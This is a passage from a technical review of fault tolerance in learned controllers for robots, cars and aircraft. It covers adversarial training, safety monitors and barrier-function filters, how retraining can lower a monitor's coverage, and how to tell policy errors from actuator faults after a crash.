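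The main exception was a pole-balancing task, where training with the replacement model gave worse results than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings chosen for the hopping robot may not have suited this task, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the robot to learn to balance the pole at all.

Training against an adversary might seem to require much more data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, proved that it need not in the replacement model. The value of a state is

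(1 − α) × (value of the best action) + α × (value of the worst action),

so a learner can plan against the adversary by estimating the values of the available actions, which it would have to do anyway. Their algorithm reaches the best possible rate of learning, and its data requirements have the same theoretical limits as those of ordinary reinforcement learning. In their experiments, it also learned faster than other methods designed for disturbed actions.

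### Measuring how much a controller tolerates

A policy trained at α = 0.1 does not necessarily tolerate a 10% loss on a real machine. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) defines tolerance by a safety requirement instead of a reward. It describes each deviation from the expected machine with a few numbers, such as multipliers on a car's steering and speed commands. A controller's tolerance is the largest set of deviations for which every possible run still meets the requirement.

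For the braking car, the inequality given earlier describes this set exactly. The set contains every pair of ε and τ for which 20τ + 33.3/ε is no more than 45. There is no such formula for a neural network in a complex simulator, so Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues search for the smallest deviation that makes the controller fail. They look for the smallest because small deviations are more likely in practice. They use one search to choose a deviation and a second to look for a run under that deviation that breaks the requirement.

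The new method was tested on six simulated systems, including a car that has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. For the car, the nearest failure it found was 0.156 from the expected settings, on a scale normalised for each system. The nearest found by an existing search tool, adapted to look for small deviations, was at 0.191. For a moon lander, the existing tool found no failure, while the new method found one at 0.020.

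For the lander, a failure at a distance of 0.020 proves that the controller does not tolerate every deviation of that size. A search that finds no failure proves much less, as with the searches for unsafe decisions. The distances are also hard to compare between machines because each has its own parameters and scale.

### Learned controllers with failed joints

Recent experiments on walking robots test how well learned policies handle lasting damage, and whether including broken joints in training is enough. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compares three policies in simulation. The first was trained on a healthy robot, and the second on one with randomly weakened joints. The third was trained like the second, but also had a network that estimated each joint's remaining strength from the last ten commands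 and responses. The table shows average results on damaged robots.

| Task | Healthy training | Weakened joints in training | Weakened joints and strength estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Four-legged Go2, flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Including the damage in training helped little by itself and did not help at all on the stacking task. A policy acting without an estimate must find one way of moving that suits many kinds of damage. Even with the estimates, the policy did better than one trained only on an undamaged robot in only 84% of the damage conditions tested on Cassie. The study covered only joints that respond too weakly and left locked and delayed joints to later work.

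A policy can learn to infer the damage without a separate estimate for each joint. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a controller for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. In each simulated run, one of its 12 joints failed at a random moment. The failed joint at first kept 25% of its torque, and the researchers reduced this towards zero as the robot learned to cope. The policy chose the joint positions and the stepping rate from its three most recent sets of measurements, taken 50 times a second.

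Using one earlier measurement along with the current one gave most of the benefit, probably because a fault shows up in how a joint moves between two readings. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often responded by walking on three legs. When a hip joint failed, it could still use that leg for support. The researchers also cut power to a rear knee on the real robot as it walked on flat ground, and the robot kept walking. They reported no success rate for this demonstration and tested stairs and ramps only in simulation.

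*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate specialist policy for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. A diagnosis network selects the specialist. In simulation, the specialists outperformed a single policy most clearly when both hind legs had failed and the robot had to drag its body. A real Go2 robot pulled itself across flat ground with its front legs when both hind legs were switched off, and crossed rocky terrain with one hind leg off. The design depends on the diagnosis, since a wrong one would select a specialist for a different fault. The policies in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rely on diagnosis even more directly, because they receive the position of a stuck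 control surface as an input.

### Physical trials with a robot that carries an arm

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed hardware results, from a Go2 robot with an arm mounted on it. The arm makes the robot top-heavy, and the robot leans to extend its reach, which is dangerous if it leans towards a failed leg. One network estimates which leg joint has failed, and another adjusts the requested lean so that less weight falls on that leg.

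In simulations that removed all torque from one leg joint at a time, an existing controller without fault tolerance kept the robot from falling in 29.4% of trials, averaged over six joints. The average was 70.3% with fault estimation but no adjustment of the lean, and 80.8% with both.

They then ran 180 physical trials in which the robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table. Each cell in the results table covers 20 of these trials.

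| Table height | Weakened joint | Joint without power | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 stayed up, 19 placed it | 20 stayed up, 18 placed it | 19 stayed up, 16 placed it |
| 75 cm | 20 stayed up, 18 placed it | 19 stayed up, 16 placed it | 17 stayed up, 14 placed it |
| 90 cm | 19 stayed up, 16 placed it | 16 stayed up, 13 placed it | 14 stayed up, 9 placed it |

In total, the robot stayed up in 164 trials and placed the object in 139. Locked joints were the hardest test because training had included only weak and dead joints. The policy still coped with many of them, but the robot fell in six of 20 trials at the greatest height, which would be far too often near people. The samples are also small, so nine successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 68%. The physical trials did not include a healthy robot or another controller for comparison,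 so they show that the method works on hardware but not how much it improves on the alternatives there.

### The price in normal operation

Verhaegen and colleagues argue that a passive design tolerates faults by giving up performance when nothing is wrong. Because faults are rare, they consider a large loss of performance unreasonable. In the cliff example, the robot that takes the inland path walks 50% further on every trip, even when no action fails. A car that always drove as if one front brake had failed, at 16.4 m/s instead of 20 m/s, would take 22% longer to cover the same distance. An active design slows the car only after it detects a fault, but it needs a reliable detector, and false alarms slow the car unnecessarily.

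This is consistent with the higher scores that Tessler and colleagues found without disturbances. By definition, no policy can outperform the best policy for an undisturbed robot on that robot, so training against an adversary can only beat ordinary training that has fallen short of that best policy. Their result therefore shows that the performance lost by preparing for disturbances can be smaller than the other benefits of adversarial training, and the pole-balancing task shows that it can also be larger.

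Caution can limit a damaged robot's reach too. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low success rate at 90 cm with a locked joint to the network that limits the robot's lean, which kept it from tilting up far enough to reach the table. When they simulated a milder fault by weakening one hind hip joint, the robot could reach targets in a space of 0.82 m³ with the network and 0.84 m³ without it, and the network did not make it less likely to fall.

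It is less clear how preparing for faults affects a healthy robot's walking. Turrisi and colleagues found that their specialists walked about as well as the single policy when no leg had failed, but the single policy had also trained with failed legs. Their comparison therefore shows only the effect of dividing the work among specialists, which required considerably more training. They ran more than 16,000 simulated robots at once so that each of the four conditions had about 4,000, and every further kind of fault would need its own simulated robots. To measure the effect of preparing for faults at all, they would have to compare these policies with a policy trained only on healthy robots, on a robot with four working legs.

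## Safety monitors that override the controller

A policy trained to cope with broken parts can still choose badly when every part works. Engineers who cannot prove that a learned policy is safe can put a safety monitor between the policy and the actuators. The monitor checks each command and, if one is unsafe, either switches to a simple backup controller or changes the command just enough to keep the system safe.

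### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers call the switching design the Simplex architecture. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's inventors wanted to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade control software while it was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller does not have to do everything the main one does. For example, a car's backup controller may only be able to stop the car.

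The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe one rule for this, model predictive shielding, in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. At each check, the monitor predicts what would happen if the main controller acted until the next check and the backup then took over. If the predicted outcome is safe, the main controller stays in charge. In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop. With ten checks a second, it travels 2 m between checks, so the monitor leaves the main controller in charge only while the obstacle is at least 35.3 m away.

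This rule can block a controller that would have been safe. For example, suppose a slow car is approaching a level crossing with no train near. If it drove on for a tenth of a second and then braked, it would stop on the tracks, so the monitor always stops it before the crossing. A method called gatekeeper also tries later times for switching to the backup manoeuvre. It finds that the car can drive on for a few seconds and brake on the far side, so it lets the car cross. Kim and colleagues attribute the excess caution to judging safety by the backup manoeuvre instead of by what the main controller would go on to do. They prove that gatekeeper lets the main controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

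### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter leaves the main controller in charge and adjusts its commands. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, describe a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step. With the limits of the actuators included, the problem is

*u*\* = arg min ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² over all *u* in *U*,

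subject to *ḣ*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) + κ(*h*ᵢ(*x*)) ≥ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *M*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the state of the system, such as the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.
- *u*₀ is the controller's command, *u* is a possible replacement, and *u*\* is the command the filter sends.
- *U* is the set of commands the actuators can carry out.
- ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² is the squared size of the change to the command.
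- *M* is the number of safety limits, and *h*ᵢ is the margin for limit *i*, which is zero or more in a safe state.
- *ḣ*ᵢ is the rate at which that margin changes under command *u*.
- κ is a function that is zero at zero and rises with the margin.

The safety margin is allowed to shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At zero it is not allowed to shrink at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Engineers call a margin with this property a control barrier function.

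For the braking car, the margin is the road left over after a full stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/12, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. If *u* is the commanded deceleration, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* + *vu*/6. With κ(*h*) = 2*h*, the constraint becomes

*u* ≥ 6(1 − 2*h*/*v*).

At 20 m/s, the filter does not change the policy's commands until the obstacle is 43.3 m away. It requires braking of at least 3 m/s² at 38.3 m and full braking at 33.3 m. If the policy already brakes harder than the filter requires, its command passes through unchanged.

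The margin has to measure more than the present distance, because a car 10 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s cannot stop in time, whatever the command. Complex machines usually have no simple formula for which states are safe, so many filters simulate a backup manoeuvre and count a state as safe if the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends somewhere the system can remain. Some limits do not fit this mathematics. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues enforce 14 constraints on a simulated spacecraft with a filter, plus a switching monitor for constraints such as fuel use.

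Sometimes the actuators cannot carry out any command that meets the constraints. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) stresses that the software must distinguish this situation from a numerical failure. A better solver can fix a numerical failure but is no help when, for example, the brakes are too weak.

Overriding commands also changes how the control loop behaves. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) gives an example in which a filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within limits, but the loop lost all its gain and phase margins while the filter was active. These margins measure how much the strength and timing of the response can change before the loop becomes unstable. Without them, a slightly weak or slow actuator might destabilise the aircraft.

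### Moving the safety argument to the monitor

With a monitor in place, the safety case has to show that the monitor intervenes in time, that its replacement commands keep the system safe, and that the policy cannot bypass the monitor to reach the actuators. These claims are about a short program and a simple manoeuvre, which engineers can verify far more easily than a large neural network. Because the safety case no longer depends on every command from the policy being safe, the developer can in principle retrain the policy without repeating the safety argument.

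Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this holds. They show that testing each proposed action separately is not enough. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and the policy proposes another action whenever the monitor rejects one. If all the proposals are unsafe and the tests err independently, the chance that the monitor accepts one of the first ten is

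1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each unsafe action the policy proposes, the chance that it approves at least one of 50 is 92%. The monitor should instead calculate a set of permitted actions, and its designers should limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. Further proposals from the policy then can't raise the risk above that limit.

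For a monitor of this kind, they prove that the probability of breaking a safety limit during a run is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the monitor has estimated for it. εₜ is the chance that the set of actions permitted at step *t* includes one that is unsafe somewhere in that range, and is zero if the monitor computes the set with a fixed, correct rule. η is the chance that the design-time safety proof, including the proof for the backup, does not hold. The policy does not appear in the bound, which holds even for a policy designed to cause harm.

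Γ is easy to underestimate. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities with a 95% range for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 true values lie within their ranges only 51% of the time. If the proof for the backup assumes braking at 6 m/s², η must include the chance that the brakes deliver less.

### When the brakes are weaker than the monitor assumes

Suppose the policy fails to brake at all. A monitor that checks continuously and assumes 6 m/s² steps in when the obstacle is 33.3 m away. If the brakes are at 60% strength, the car needs 55.6 m to stop, so the monitor acts 22 m too late. The car hits the obstacle at

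√(400 − 2 × 3.6 × 33.3) ≈ 12.6 m/s.

The same monitor would have prevented the crash if the brakes had been sound. It corrects the policy error but uses the same weak brakes as the policy, so it does not protect against the implementation error. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance, similarly concludes that Simplex mainly protects the controller and its firmware.

The simplest remedy is for the monitor to always assume weak brakes. The table shows the results when the obstacle is visible from far enough away.

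| Actual braking | Monitor assumes 6 m/s² | Monitor assumes 3.6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | Stops just in time | Stops 22 m short of the obstacle |
| 3.6 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s | Stops just in time |

A car with sound brakes therefore pays for this protection by braking much earlier than it needs to.

### Learning how strong the actuators are

An adaptive monitor starts cautiously and relaxes as it measures the machine's response. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, developed a filter that works as follows:

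1. Engineers supply a range for each unknown quantity, such as the machine's mass or the strength of an actuator.
2. As the machine runs, an estimator compares commands with responses. It produces a best estimate of each quantity and a guaranteed limit on the error.
3. The filter uses the estimates to predict the backup manoeuvre, and calculates how far the real manoeuvre could stray from the prediction.
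4. It reduces the safety margin accordingly, then chooses the command closest to the controller's that is safe for every value still possible.

If the engineers know only that the car's brakes deliver between 3.6 and 6 m/s², a monitor that works on this principle first intervenes at 55.6 m. Once the monitor has narrowed the range to between 5.4 and 6 m/s², it can wait to intervene until 37 m.

Daş and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that was 59% heavier than its model, so the same thrust gave it only 63% of the expected acceleration. This loss is close to that of the car's weak brakes. An ordinary filter intervened late, and the quadrotor sank below its minimum height. The adaptive filter kept it within all its limits.

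The filter is most conservative at the start, when the estimates are poorest, and longer backup manoeuvres make it more conservative because prediction errors build up. If the reduced margin leaves the filter with no acceptable command, the system switches to a backup controller, which engineers must have verified for the whole range of possible values.

The guarantee also requires the unknown quantities to stay constant and within the stated range. A sudden leak breaks this assumption. If the car's braking deceleration drops to 3.6 m/s² after the monitor has set its lower bound at 5.4 m/s², the monitor still doesn't brake until the car is 37 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 11.5 m/s. An adaptive monitor also needs a fault detector that widens the range again.

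Designers can also make safety degrade gradually as errors grow. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), a filter keeps the system in its original safe set when actuator errors are small. When the errors are larger, it keeps the system in a bigger set whose size depends on the error. A car, for example, could stop slightly beyond the intended line, which is acceptable if the designers have left enough space before the obstacle.

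### Flight tests on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force.

Their monitor, Guardrails, blends two commands instead of solving an optimisation problem:

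*u* = (1 − λ)*u*₀ + λ*u*_b.

Here *u*₀ is the pilot's command and *u*_b is the command from the backup controller, which flies a level 180-degree turn. The weight λ depends on the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now. This weight is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from every limit, so the pilot flies freely. It rises as the margin shrinks and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control.

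The researchers reported that Guardrails passed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot kept partial control throughout. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to enter forbidden airspace, and the monitor sometimes rolled the aircraft in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

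Guardrails kept every command within the g-force limits of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured force exceeded those limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple delay in the monitor's model. These were small implementation errors, since the commands themselves were within limits. Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting the commands more tightly or modeling the actuators better.

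The monitor also had side effects. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene further from the floor than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly.

If the test points are treated as independent trials, 14 successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19%. The tests show that the monitor can handle bad commands on a real aircraft, but they did not include a learned controller or a deliberately weakened actuator.

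### A hazard analysis of a monitored neural network

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied STPA to a hypothetical test on the same F-16 or a Learjet. A neural network flies the test aircraft into formation behind a piloted lead aircraft, and a filter prevents collisions and keeps the test aircraft inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot if the test aircraft exceeds limits such as its maximum angle of attack. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

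The analysis produced four groups of requirements for the filter:

- It must correct any command that would bring the aircraft too close to another or take it out of the permitted airspace.
- Its corrections must respect the limits of the airframe, the flight envelope and the pilot's body.
- It must intervene only when necessary.
- If it cannot produce a safe command, it must alert the safety pilot and hand over control.

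The requirements on corrections and unnecessary intervention address policy errors that the monitor itself could introduce. The 737 MAX crashes showed that an automatic function can endanger a sound aircraft by intervening when it should not. If a monitor replaces a good command with a bad one, the vehicle as a whole has made a policy error, even though the controller's policy was right. Investigators can see this only if the recorder stores both the original command and its replacement.

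The analysts also found that the system needs a check before anyone switches the filter on, because there may be no correction that can keep the aircraft safe if it starts too close to the boundary or to the lead aircraft. They left the designers to set acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions.

### What a monitor can guarantee with incomplete information

A monitor may not have the information it needs to distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, and its brakes either work properly or cannot slow it by more than 3.6 m/s². Driving on for another half second is safe if the brakes work properly but not if they are weak, because only 50 m would remain and the car would need 55.6 m to stop.

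Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that every monitor in this position must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In this example, α is the chance that the monitor lets the car drive on when the brakes are weak, and β is the chance that it stops the car when the brakes are good. δ measures how well the monitor's observations distinguish the two cases. It is 0 if the cases look identical to the monitor and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

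With good brakes, the monitor lets the car drive on with probability 1 − β. With weak brakes, its observations differ by at most δ, so it lets the car drive on with probability at least 1 − β − δ. That probability cannot exceed α, which gives the inequality.

If the two cases look identical to the monitor and it allows 95% of the safe decisions to drive on, it also allows at least 95% of the dangerous ones. At δ = 0.7, it allows at least 25% of the dangerous ones.

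The monitor can sometimes raise δ with a test, such as braking lightly. This test reveals brakes that always deliver 40% less than commanded, but δ stays at zero for brakes that deliver too little only in hard braking, because light braking doesn't expose that fault.

Designers can still make the car safe without distinguishing the two cases. A hard braking test before each journey might rule out weak brakes. Otherwise, the monitor can switch to a backup that works in both cases or permit only actions that are safe in both, such as braking at 60 m. A car that relies on these precautions will often slow down unnecessarily.

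### How further training can make a monitored car less safe

Many monitors have no proven bound on their errors, so engineers estimate how often they work. The usual measure is coverage, the share of would-be crashes that the monitor prevents. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (SAFECOMP 2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli show why engineers can get the wrong crash rate for a new version of the policy if they multiply its crash rate without the monitor by the share of crashes the monitor failed to prevent with an earlier version.

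A monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevents, depends on the kinds of hazards the policy creates. Suppose that over some distance an early policy creates 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, each of which would cause a crash without the monitor. If the monitor prevents 90% of the easy crashes and 20% of the hard ones, 8 + 16 = 24 crashes remain. After more training, the policy creates 30 easy hazards and 30 hard ones over the same distance. The policy alone would now cause 60 crashes instead of 100, but with the monitor there are 3 + 24 = 27 crashes, more than before, because coverage has fallen from 76% to 55%.

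Coverage can fall even as the car becomes safer. If training had removed the same 50 easy hazards without adding any hard ones, coverage would have fallen to 62%, but crashes would also have dropped, to 19. The monitored car becomes more dangerous only if the policy creates more of the hazards the monitor handles badly.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages of training. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios that combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The monitor was an ordinary program that used a laser scanner to track obstacles and braked when the car came too close to one.

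The researchers let each saved version of the controller drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed every crash with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds. This method isolates the monitor's effect on each crash, but it leaves out crashes that the monitor might cause, for example by braking for no reason in front of another car. The table compares the second saved version with the fifth.

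| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The later version was safer by itself at every level of traffic, but less safe with the monitor. The difference in default traffic could be due to chance, though it is in the same direction at all four levels. Averaged over the four levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that coverage had not changed would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

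These cars crashed far more often than any real product could be allowed to, and the researchers do not claim the effect is common. But their experiment shows that it can happen, so developers cannot simply assume in a safety case that it will not. The researchers conclude that developers need to test the policy and the monitor together after every round of training.

Wan, Xie and colleagues claim that developers can retrain a policy without a new safety argument. This applies when the developers have a bound on the monitor's errors, because the bound holds for every possible policy, including the worst. If they have only a coverage figure, they have to measure it again after retraining, because coverage is an average over the hazards that one policy created, and a new policy might create only those the monitor misses.

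Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues found that their spacecraft policies, when trained with the monitor switched on, came to depend on it in risky states unless each intervention reduced the reward. This penalty teaches the policy to avoid hazards the monitor catches, so most of the remaining hazards could be ones the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further, but they leave the question to later work.

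### Shared sensors and shared models

Only the monitor used the laser scanner in the driving experiment, so a shared sensor does not explain the fall in coverage. In many designs, though, the policy and the monitor share parts, so one fault can defeat both. In the formation-flying test, the neural network, the filter and the separate monitor all receive the same position reports. If the lead aircraft reports the wrong position, the network may steer towards the real aircraft while the filter detects no danger.

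Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues respond by having both aircraft check the reports for implausible values and follow a contingency plan if the errors are too large. The safety pilot also watches the lead aircraft directly, which is a more independent check and one reason to fly only in daylight and clear weather. An aircraft with nobody on board would need another source of position data.

A monitor may not be independent of the controller even if the design diagram shows it as a separate box. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that the safety case must also examine shared power, processors, communication links, memory and timing. For example, a monitor that runs on the same computer as the policy may respond late when the policy is using the most processing power.

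Designers can run the safe controller on isolated hardware, as in the BlueBox system. *Systemization of Knowledge* reviews this system and BFT++, in which the backup receives each input slightly later than the main controller. If a malicious input crashes the main controller, the backup can discard that input before processing it. The delay has to be short enough for the machine to coast through it safely.

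Separate hardware does not help if both computers make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensors, and *GURU* (2026) notes that the nuclear industry relies on diverse designs to protect against software faults common to every copy. Diverse monitors can still fail together, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. For example, thick fog can impair both a camera and a laser scanner.

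The risk is greater when the monitor is a learned model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey models that predict the results of a machine's actions. They warn that a model that both proposes and evaluates actions can make the same error in both roles, because the roles share data and internal representations. A gap in the training data could then lead the policy to steer towards an obstacle while the monitor predicts a clear road.

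The policy and the monitor can both fail because they share one wrong number. If engineers assume the car can brake at 6 m/s² both in the simulator that trains the policy and in the monitor's stopping formula, both will act too late if the real brakes are weaker. Engineers can find this error by measuring the brakes on the real car, or by having the monitor estimate their strength from each stop. If the brakes fail completely, even a monitor with its own sensors, computer and model needs another way to stop the car, such as a separate brake.

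## Finding out which class caused a failure

When a car hits an obstacle despite its safety monitor, engineers have to decide what to repair. They need to know whether the policy braked too late or the brakes had a fault, such as a leaking brake line, because neither retraining the policy nor replacing the brakes would fix both problems. Restoring an earlier policy may not help either, since it cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Improves the Robot?*).

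A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. If a leak weakens one car's brakes and causes a crash, and engineers respond by retraining the policy on the recording, every car in the fleet may learn to brake earlier than necessary while the leak keeps growing.

### Four records

To locate the error, investigators need to know what the controller perceived, what it commanded, what the actuators applied and how the plant responded. Each comparison in the table covers one part of the control loop.

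| Comparison | Meaning of a mismatch | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Real situation and the controller's estimate | The controller misjudged its surroundings | Policy error, if a better rule could have allowed for the bad reading |
| Estimate and command | The rule was wrong for the situation | Policy error |
| Command and applied force | The command was lost, late or too weakly executed | Implementation error |
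| Applied force and response | The road or vehicle did not behave as the designers assumed | Implementation error, unless the controller should have allowed for it |

The first comparison needs evidence from outside the controller. If the car did not detect the obstacle, its recorded estimates show an empty road, and the decision not to brake looks sensible. Raw camera images or another vehicle's recording can reveal the mistake. Investigators also need the software version and the designers' written assumptions, because they cannot judge the response without knowing what deceleration the designers expected.

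All the records need a common clock. In case A of the braking example, the whole error is a delay of 0.75 seconds. If the brake unit's clock runs half a second behind the controller's, the records will show the brakes' delay as half a second shorter than it was.

Many learned policies send a batch of commands at a time. Gao and colleagues describe a safeguard that gives each batch an expiry time and withholds the batch after that time unless the system rechecks it. The log should record the expiry, or investigators may mistake a command that the software withheld for one that the wiring lost.

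### A gap of 2.4 m/s²

The difference between the response that engineers expect from a command and the response they measure is called a residual. In case B, the controller commands a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the car slows at 3.6 m/s², so the residual is

6 − 3.6 = 2.4 m/s².

Something went wrong after the command left the controller, but a leaking brake line and an icy road can both produce this number. Brake pressure and wheel speed readings show which one was the cause.

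| Measurement | Leaking brake line | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pressure | About 60% of what the command requires | Full when the wheels begin to slide |
| Wheel speed | Close to the speed of the car | Far below the speed of the car, or zero |

For the 1,600 kg car in the earlier example, full braking requires 9,600 N. With the leak, the pressure is enough for only 5,760 N, and this shortfall accounts for the whole residual. On ice, the pressure is enough for 9,600 N, but the tyres cannot pass that force to the road.

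An anti-lock system complicates the diagnosis because it releases the brakes when a wheel starts to slide, so the pressure may be low on ice too. Investigators then need the pressure the anti-lock system requested and the wheel speeds just before it intervened.

A slope can also produce a residual. On a 10% descent, gravity reduces the car's deceleration by about 1 m/s². An accelerometer aligned with the car responds to the braking force but not to gravity's pull along the road, so it still reads 6 m/s² while the car slows at only 5 m/s². The difference between the two measurements gives the slope.

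Engineers have to allow for measurement error before they treat a residual as a fault. If they calculate deceleration from two speed readings half a second apart, and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s, the result can be wrong by up to 0.4 m/s². A residual of 2.4 m/s² is well above that error, but one of 0.3 m/s² may be noise.

The residual also has to be calculated from the command sent to the brakes, rather than from the deceleration the controller wanted. In the earlier example of gentle braking with brakes at 60% strength, the controller wants 2 m/s², commands about 3.3, and gets 2. The tracking error (the difference between wanted and measured deceleration) is zero, but the residual between the command and the response is about 1.3. Gao and colleagues warn that small tracking errors do not prove that a model of the machine is valid.

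A residual of zero does not rule out a policy error either. Investigators can find the error in case A only by comparing the time of the command with the distance to the obstacle.

### When a monitor changes the command

If the car has a safety monitor, the policy's proposed commands must also be recorded, because they may differ from the commands that reach the brakes. Suppose the policy proposes no braking as the car approaches an obstacle, and the monitor orders full braking just in time. A log of only the final commands contains a prompt stop with no residual, so the policy looks sound.

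If the log contains only the policy's proposals and the car's response, the brakes seem to have acted without a command, so a policy error looks like an implementation error. Investigators need the policy's proposal, the command the monitor substituted for it and the force the brakes applied.

Zhou and colleagues recommend logging proposed and executed actions separately because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy. For example, two cars might each drive 10,000 km without a crash, one with two interventions by its monitor and the other with 400. The second car's policy needs attention, although some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. Engineers can check whether each one was needed by replaying it in simulation with the monitor switched off. They should also log the monitor's settings, since Zhou and colleagues note that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions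 can hide declining safety.

The same distinction matters when the policy learns from its own driving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the critic, the part of a learning program that estimates how good an action is, should learn from the action the machine executed. Otherwise, if the policy proposed carrying on but the machine stopped safely, the critic may credit the safe outcome to the proposal, and the policy learns that carrying on was safe.

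### Replaying the crash

Residuals show where a system departed from its design, but not whether the departure caused the crash. To find out, engineers can replay the situation in a simulator with a sound policy, then with healthy actuators, then with both. The table gives the outcomes for a car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 45 m ahead.

| What went wrong | Original impact | Sound policy, same brakes | Same policy, healthy brakes | Both sound |
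|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking 15 m late (case A) | 6.3 m/s | Stops | 6.3 m/s | Stops |
| Brakes at 60% (case B) | 8.7 m/s | 8.7 m/s | Stops | Stops |
| 15 m late, brakes at 60% | 13.6 m/s | 8.7 m/s | 6.3 m/s | Stops |
| 8 m late, brakes at 80% | 6.7 m/s | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The first two rows have one cause each. In the third, neither repair alone prevents the crash, so an engineer who tried them one at a time and looked only for a safe stop would wrongly conclude that neither the policy nor the brakes were at fault. In the fourth, either repair alone prevents the crash, but both are still worth making because an error left unrepaired would reduce the safety margin on the next journey.

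If the car crashes even when the policy and its implementation are both sound, something else caused the crash. For example, an obstacle may appear 30 m ahead, too close for any braking command to stop the car in time.

The result depends on where the replay begins. If the controller had data showing that its brakes were weak, no braking command in a replay from 45 m prevents the crash, but a replay from a minute earlier shows that the car was going too fast for its brakes. The replay must therefore start no later than the controller's first evidence of the fault. The substitute policy must also use only information that the original had, or the test judges the original with hindsight.

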